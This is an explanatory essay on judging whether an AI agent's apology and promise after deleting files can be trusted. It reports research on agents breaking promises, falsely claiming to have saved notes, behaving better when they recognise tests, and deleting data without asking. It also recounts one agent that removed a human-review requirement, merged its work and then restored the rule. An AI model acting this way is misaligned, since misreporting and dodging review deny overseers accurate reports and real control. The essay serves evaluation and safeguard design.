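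Where agents broke their word most often, they had already written more than 90 percent of the breaches into their private plans. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which someone has to bear a cost or everyone loses. Only 4.5 percent of its breaches there were planned, so it mostly seems to have changed its plan after the others said what they would do. The researchers point out that the plans are text written by the model and may not reflect what caused the choice.

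How often each model broke its promises varied by game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept its word in every round of a game where the group's reward depended on its least hard-working member, but broke it in 62 percent of cases in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Across all three models and six games, the rate of broken promises ranged from 0 to 98.6 percent. A model's perfect record in one kind of situation is therefore weak evidence that it will keep its promises in another.

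The rate of broken promises could also change quickly enough to make a forecast from a few early trials badly wrong. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, every Claude agent broke its promise in the first round, but only 6 percent did in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12 and 28 percent.

A broken promise isn't always harmful, either. In the restaurant game, Llama 4 Maverick's agents broke their promises 98 percent of the time, mostly by saying they would order the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. This left the group better off than if everyone had ordered the expensive meal. A user who has lost files would still want an agent whose statements match its actions, because otherwise the user can't plan around it.

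Reading the agent's reasoning may not reveal a breach. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned nine models a promise, which the models broke in 56.6 percent of scenarios. The researchers used a second model to review the reasoning behind 20,428 breaches, and most of it showed little or no recognition that the agent was breaking its promise. The models broke the promise in 73 percent of opportunities to help themselves without hurting the group, compared with 38 percent of opportunities to gain at the group's expense.

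The researchers suggest that models which break assigned promises would probably break their own too. That doesn't follow, since a person may feel less bound by a promise someone else made in their name. The experiment with private plans is better evidence because its agents made their own promises.

### Promises to users

Agents playing these games could gain by breaking their word. An assistant working for a user usually has no such motive, but it can still agree to a procedure and then ignore it. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, asked six models to check 50 files by reading each one individually. Under the default wording, none did so in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure all ten times, then each time used a tool that processed the files in a batch.

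Changing the situation worked much better than relying on the agreement. When Shin removed the batch tool, average compliance rose from 0 to 75 percent. A single corrective message repaired the behaviour in all 30 sessions in which he tried it. He is the study's only author and the models are now old, so the rates may not hold for current agents. But the effect of the correction is a reason to be wary of testing a promise in the same conversation, where the agent can still read the complaint.

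The agents' final replies rarely showed whether they had followed the procedure. Nine people read the replies without seeing the logs, and their majority verdict was wrong for all 15 sessions in which the agent had followed it. Shin argues that no reader could reliably tell from the replies alone. Language models given the same replies were right 40 to 53 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent for guessing among three options, so the replies contained a little information about compliance but far less than the logs.

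A user can immediately reject a promise that an agent has no means of keeping, such as "I'll remember that next time" from an assistant with no memory. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied such promises in *Empty Commitments* by giving models 293 requests to do something later. Four small open models with no tools available promised something impossible or claimed to have already done it in 45.9 percent of replies. The rate was 82 percent for requests to remember something.

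The automatic checker sometimes flagged replies that human reviewers considered acceptable. Even after allowing for this, Tang and colleagues put the failure rate for the small models at 31.5 percent or higher. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 percent of replies and usually explained that it could not do what the user asked, but it also judged its own answers.

Even when the small models had a memory tool that could save notes for later conversations, 10.4 percent of their replies claimed to have saved something without saving it. A user who reads "I've made a note never to do this again" needs to open the file to know whether the note exists.

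### Replaying the situation

Even when an agent can keep a promise, someone needs to test whether it will. Suppose the agent that followed pointers to a developer's working files in September 2026 had promised to check where a folder leads before deleting it. The developer could build a harmless copy of the situation, with dummy files and pointers, and give the agent the same clean-up task many times. Anthropic already tests its models for destructive actions in a similar way, by having them continue transcripts from Claude Code.

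The promise has to be specific enough for the tester to tell whether the agent broke it. "I will be more careful" is compatible with almost any behavior, but the tester can check the log to see whether the agent kept a promise like "I will list the folders and check each one for pointers first." Before running the test, the tester should decide what counts as a breach, including ways of getting round the wording, such as emptying the files instead of deleting them. The tester should also record whether the agent finishes the task, because an agent can keep its promise without being useful by refusing to touch any folder.

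The tester first needs to know how often the fault happens without a promise. To measure this, the tester cuts the log just before the deletion and has the agent continue from that point many times. The tester can then give the agent the same choice in four other settings.

| Setting | What the agent can read | What a low breach rate would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | The fault, the apology and the promise | The agent keeps the promise while it is in view |
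| New conversation | Only the new task | The agent's general tendency is safe |
| New conversation with a memory file | The task and the saved promise | The note works as a reminder |
| Any of these, under pressure | Also an obstacle that a breach would remove | The promise holds when it is inconvenient |

The test is easiest to pass within the same conversation, where the user's complaint alone may explain any improvement. To check this, the tester can edit the transcript and randomly assign each run one of three versions: one with the complaint and the promise, one with only the complaint, and one with neither. Random assignment fixes the main weakness of the Prisoner's Dilemma study, in which the agent chose when to apologise.

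In a new conversation, the promise is no longer in the agent's context, so the breach rate should return to its original level unless someone has changed the model or its setup. If the rate does return to that level, the promise covered only the conversation in which it was made. That may be all the user needs, unless the agent said "never again".

For the memory-file setting, the agent should write the note itself, since the test is partly about whether it will. The tester then opens a new conversation that loads the file. A useful comparison is a plain rule in the user's own words, such as "check every folder for pointers before deleting it". If the plain rule works as well, the apology around the promise adds nothing, and the user may as well write the rule.

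A good way to pressure the agent to break its promise is to add an obstacle that makes the forbidden act the quickest way to finish, such as a full disk or a script that fails on folders it can't delete. The agent at PocketOS had run into this sort of trouble with its login credentials when it deleted the company's live database. An announced deadline is a worse choice, because in Shin's experiment the words "deadline tomorrow" made all six models more likely to follow the procedure. The pressure also should not come from the user saying "just delete it", because the person who received a promise can release the agent from it.

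### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent breaks its promise with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no breach in n runs is (1 − p)^n. An agent that breaks its promise 5 percent of the time has a 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent, chance of 60 clean runs. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 60 clean runs rule out true breach rates above about 4.9 percent, but not lower ones.

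| Clean runs with no breach | Highest breach rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Dividing three by the number of clean runs is a useful shortcut. The first row roughly matches the developer's position in the September case after ten successful recovery tasks. At a 5 percent breach rate, an agent that cleans up a folder every working day has a better than even chance of a breach within three weeks.

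A clean result is strong evidence of change only if the fault was common before the promise. If the agent followed the pointers in 18 of 60 runs before it made the promise and in none of 60 afterwards, its behavior has clearly changed. But if the original rate was 3 percent, the agent would have a 16 percent chance of 60 clean runs without any change. Rare faults need many more runs, because a small test for a very rare fault will almost always come out clean even if the agent hasn't changed.

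Sixty replays of one transcript also test the promise in only one situation. Varying the folder names, the kind of pointer and the task gives a better test of the promise, although the arithmetic becomes less exact because runs within one variation tend to resemble each other. The choice of situation can matter a lot, as in the games with private plans, where one model's record ranged from perfect honesty to breaking most of its promises.

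### When the agent recognises the test

All of this assumes that the agent behaves in the test as it would in real use. A hypothetical agent might always keep its promise when it recognises a test, but break it one time in five when it thinks the work is real. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, it will breach in only 2 percent of test runs and have a 30 percent chance of completing 60 runs without a breach. Its breach rate in real use would be 20 percent, ten times the rate in tests. More clean runs would not solve the problem, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the rate in tests.

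Current models are good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. This measures whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they wonder about it unprompted. In all six models studied in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple probe of the model's internals could also separate test prompts from real ones.

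An agent may recognise a test without mentioning it, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that counting how often agents mention being tested may therefore be unreliable. Models also differ in how often they voice such suspicions. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does so significantly more than earlier models did.

Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. In a 2025 study cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), only five of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1 percent when they thought they were being observed. But researchers have also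 changed how often models act covertly by adding thoughts about being tested to their written reasoning or removing them. One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a model because it seemed to recognise its tests.

The newest models may be more sensitive to being tested than those in the reassuring studies. Anthropic's investigators used interpretability tools to check whether recognising a test had influenced what Claude Mythos 5.2 did, and found signs of this in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The company did not report whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

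*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task that tempted models to cheat. When peralice added a line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour, cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34 to 7 percent, while cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. A fall as large as Fable 5.2's would be enough to turn a poor record of keeping promises into a good one. However, the work took a couple of days and covers one line in one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also shows how the model reacts to being told about a test, which may differ from how it reacts when it only suspects one.

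A tester can borrow the method and add the same line to half of the replays. If breaches are rarer in that half, the agent behaves better when it believes it is being tested, and a result with no breaches deserves less trust. If the breach rate is the same in both halves, the result is harder to interpret, because being tested may not affect the agent's behaviour, or the agent may have recognised the test in both halves.

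A more realistic replay also helps. In the 12-model study, the verdicts depended partly on which model had written the transcript, so the agent's own log is a better starting point than a scenario written by another model. Dummy files should look like files someone has worked on for years.

Ordinary use avoids the problem because the agent is right to think the situation is real. A user can keep backups out of the agent's reach, let it work, and log each time the promise applies. If that happens once each working day, reaching 60 occasions takes twelve weeks, and the company may well have replaced the model by then.

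## Weighing the evidence together

Suppose an AI agent at a small publishing house deletes a folder of edited manuscripts while tidying a shared drive. It writes to Ruth, the office manager: "I deleted the manuscripts because I took the folder for a duplicate. I am sorry. I will list what is in a folder and ask you before I delete anything. It won't happen again." Ruth has withdrawn the agent's access and must decide whether to restore it. The message contains all four claims an apology can make: an account, regret, an intention and a forecast.

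### The likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists weigh evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one proposition is true divided by its probability if a rival proposition is true. A ratio of 1 is neutral, and a ratio below 1 supports the rival (Champod, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016, *ENFSI guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science*).

Evidence for one explanation has to be weighed against the rival explanation. Gunshot residue on a suspect's hands is consistent with having fired a gun, but that gives the residue no weight until someone asks how probable it would be if the suspect had only stood nearby. A warm apology is likewise consistent with sincerity, but Ruth also needs to know how often insincere apologies are just as warm.

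To update a belief, she multiplies her starting odds by the ratio. Even odds, or 1 to 1, mean a probability of 50 percent. Evidence with a ratio of 3 raises those odds to 3 to 1, or 75 percent.

### What reading the apology adds

The message strikes Ruth as sincere. When people judge other people, they believe 61 percent of truths and 53 percent of lies, according to Bond and DePaulo. Her impression therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.61 ÷ 0.53, or about 1.15, which raises her estimate from 50 percent to a little over 53. If the message had struck her as insincere, her estimate would have fallen to about 45 percent.

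Applying these rates to an AI probably overstates how informative the cue is. Bond and DePaulo found that people judge lies better when they can hear them than when they can only see them, and Ruth has only typed text. Developers also train agents to write contrite apologies whether or not their promises are reliable, which should push the ratio towards 1. Nobody has measured this ratio for AI apologies.

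### What sixty replays add

Ruth's technician then copies the drive as it was before the deletion and gives the agent the same job sixty times with its promise in view. The agent never breaks the promise. If it breaks its promise in 1 percent of clean-ups, the chance of this result is 0.99^60, or about 0.55. If it does so in 10 percent, the chance is 0.9^60, or about 0.0018. The result is about 300 times more probable at the lower rate, so if the two rates started out equally likely, the probability of the lower one is now 99.7 percent.

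That figure depends heavily on the rival rate.

| Rival breach rate | Chance of 60 clean replays | Ratio in favour of a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0018 | About 300 |
| 5% | 0.046 | 12 |
| 2% | 0.30 | 1.8 |

Sixty replays without a breach can nearly rule out a breach rate of 10 percent, but they hardly help Ruth tell a rate of 1 percent from 2 percent. A single breach among the sixty would cut the ratio in the top row from about 300 to 28.

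The starting odds should also account for the deletion. If it happened on the agent's first clean-up, it was ten times more probable at a rate of 10 percent than at 1 percent. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before that day should therefore begin the replays at 10 to 1 against the lower rate, and would finish at about 97 percent.

### A probe when insincere promises are rare

If the agent runs on a model with public weights, the technician could also apply a probe to its promise. No validated probe for insincere promises exists, so this example assumes one that flags 60 percent of insincere promises and 2 percent of sincere ones. These rates are close to *AgentDecept*'s results for false reports, but *AgentDecept* counted detections per run and false alarms per turn, so dividing one of its figures by the other would not give a proper ratio.

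At the assumed rates, an insincere promise is 30 times as likely to be flagged as a sincere one. If half of all promises are insincere, a flagged promise has about a 97 percent chance of being insincere. But an even split is a convention of laboratory studies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's work, calls the even split of truths and lies in these studies ubiquitous. The table shows the results for 10,000 promises when insincere ones are less common.

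| Insincere promises | Insincere and flagged | Sincere and flagged | Chance that a flagged promise is insincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 100 | 97% |
| 25% | 1,500 | 150 | 91% |
| 2% | 120 | 196 | 38% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 200 | 3% |

The probe is equally good in every row, but nearly all the flags in the bottom row are false alarms because so many of the promises there are sincere.

It is hard to know which row applies. *AgentDecept* tested agents under pressures such as conflicting orders or broken tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave deceptive reports in about 25 percent of the runs with a clear verdict, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in about 2 percent, and Claude Opus 5 in none of 472.

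The rate also varies with who is using the agent. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously oversold their work in 1.8 percent of sessions from a public dataset, but in 0.1 percent of sessions from Transluce's own staff. All these figures concern false reports, and the rate for insincere promises could be quite different.

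### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

It is easy to count the same evidence twice. If ten of Ruth's colleagues read the apology and all find it sincere, multiplying the odds by 1.15 for each verdict raises her estimate from 50 to 80 percent. But they all read the same four sentences. The tenth verdict should count only for what it adds to the first nine, and if all ten colleagues are responding to "I am sorry", it adds almost nothing. A probe's result and a human reader's judgment can also overlap when both depend on the same features of a transcript.

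Ruth might also rely on the record of a different model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma games that Ufeoshi and colleagues ran, Claude cooperated more often after a mutual defection if it had apologised, while Mistral cooperated much less often if it had. An apology therefore had a ratio above 1 as a sign of future cooperation for Claude, but below 1 for Mistral.

Later versions of the same model can also behave very differently. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, lists failure rates on a test of destructive actions of 25.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2 percent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 percent for Mythos Preview. But newer models are not always safer. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, continue the same partly finished coding sessions, the newer model more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting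 cloud data without asking, although the absolute rates were low for both.

An older version's record still has some value. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways. Overall, their method did no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but it was more useful for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed. Ruth could therefore use the old record as a starting point after an upgrade, but she should run the replays again.

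The same study shows how replays can mislead. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the next reply, and compared its rate of misbehaviour with the rate after release. Their worst prediction was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test set-up and the real product.

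The remedy is to recreate the original situation closely. When Williams and colleagues replayed coding sessions, a second model simulated the outside tools. At first, a model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to chance, after the researchers supplied the original tool results, the code as it was that day, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. For Ruth's replays, the technician should also reproduce any errors the drive returned that day, because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

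Even a modest doubt about the replays greatly reduces their weight. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that an agent with a 10 percent breach rate in real use would breach only 1 percent of the time in the replays. The chance of sixty clean runs from such an agent rises from 0.0018 to about 0.056, and the ratio falls from about 300 to 10. More replays can't raise the ratio above 10, so the technician would do better to make the replays more realistic.

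Finally, Ruth might mistake evidence of regret for evidence that the agent will keep its promise. Champod and colleagues describe a burglary in which DNA from blood on a broken window is more than a billion times more probable if the suspect left the blood. The DNA on the burglar's hammer is only about 400 times more probable if the suspect handled it, because his DNA could have reached it indirectly. Each ratio applies only to the question it was calculated for, so Ruth cannot multiply a ratio for regret by a ratio for the breach rate.

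Knowing whether an agent is regretful helps predict its behavior only to the extent that regretful agents behave better, and nobody has measured whether they do, or by how much. Suppose regretful agents breached 8 percent of the time and other agents 10 percent. Raising Ruth's confidence in the agent's regret from 50 to 90 percent would then lower the expected breach rate only from 9 to 8.2 percent.

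The available cases give little reason to expect a large difference. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes destructive actions while internal evidence indicates it is aware they are transgressive. Transluce mentions coding agents that "cheat, apologize when caught, and go right back to cheating". During everyday use inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol could not find three virtual machines a user told it to delete, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking. It later acknowledged that work might have been lost, but stopped only after the user objected.

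### Which evidence bears on which claim

| Evidence | Account | Regret | Intention | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and voice | Gives details to check | Almost none | Shows whether the promise is specific enough to test | Almost none |
| Answers checked against logs | Strong for acts and damage, weaker for causes | Weak | Weak, unless a plan predates the act | Useful if they reveal a fault to fix |
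| Internal activity | May show that the model represented a statement as false | Most direct, but inconclusive | Largely untested | Weak until someone links it to conduct |
| Replays and later conduct | Can test a stated cause | Weak | Indirect | Strong for the same model in similar conditions |

Ruth can check most of the account in an afternoon. The agent says it mistook the folder for a duplicate. If its log shows that it compared the file names but never opened the files, the explanation is plausible and suggests making the agent compare the contents. She has almost no evidence of whether the agent feels regret, but she doesn't need to know that to decide about access.

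### The cost of each mistake

How much evidence Ruth needs depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose each clean-up by the agent saves £20 of staff time, and losing the manuscripts for good would cost £20,000 in repeated editing. The agent is then worth using only if it causes such a loss in fewer than 1 in 1,000 clean-ups. Showing that would take nearly 3,000 replays without a breach. Even if Ruth were certain that the breach rate was 1 percent, each clean-up would save £20 at an expected loss of £200.

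If there is a nightly backup and restoring a folder costs £200 of someone's time, the break-even rate rises to 10 percent, and 29 clean replays are enough to make a higher rate implausible. At a rate of 1 percent, the expected loss per clean-up is £2.

With the backup in place, wrongly refusing access becomes the more expensive mistake. At one clean-up per working day, Ruth would lose about £4,500 a year in net savings by refusing an agent whose breach rate was 1 percent. She could also blame the agent for a fault that lies elsewhere. If the drive's software had mislabelled the folder as a duplicate, replacing the agent would not fix the fault.

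Making the agent ask permission for everything has drawbacks too. OpenAI now tests whether its models avoid work by seeking confirmation they don't need. Ruth might also start approving requests without reading them.

### Decisions that need no verdict on sincerity

Backups protect the manuscripts whether or not the agent is sorry, as long as the agent cannot access the backups and someone has tested restoring a file.

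Limited permissions can replace part of the promise. The agent promised to ask before deleting anything. Ruth can remove its permission to delete files and let it move them to a holding folder that only she can empty, so it has to ask.

Reports of deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026 support this approach. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), every reported case occurred in a mode that gave the agent full access, and none occurred when the agent had to seek approval or worked in a sandbox, a closed-off area it cannot leave. This evidence is limited because people whose sandbox worked had nothing to report, and it isn't clear how many people used each mode.

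The agent must also be unable to change the limits. Transluce found that written rules in a project's instruction file were not enough to stop agents from bypassing review. In one session, an agent removed the requirement for a human reviewer, merged its work into the main code and then put the requirement back. Ruth should therefore set the permissions from an account whose password the agent cannot read.

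She can then return access in stages, each of which limits what a broken promise can do.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Likely worst result of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the drive and list suspected duplicates | A wrong list |
| 2 | Edit copies, which Ruth checks before using | Wasted work |
| 3 | Move files to the holding folder | Files missing until Ruth puts them back |
| 4 | Delete files in one backed-up folder | A restore from last night's backup, and a day's edits lost |

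Before starting, Ruth should decide how many clean-ups the agent must complete without a breach to pass each stage. A breach sends it back one stage, and a new model or a change to the drive's software sends it back to the beginning. She can start the first stage that afternoon, since the agent only needs permission to read.
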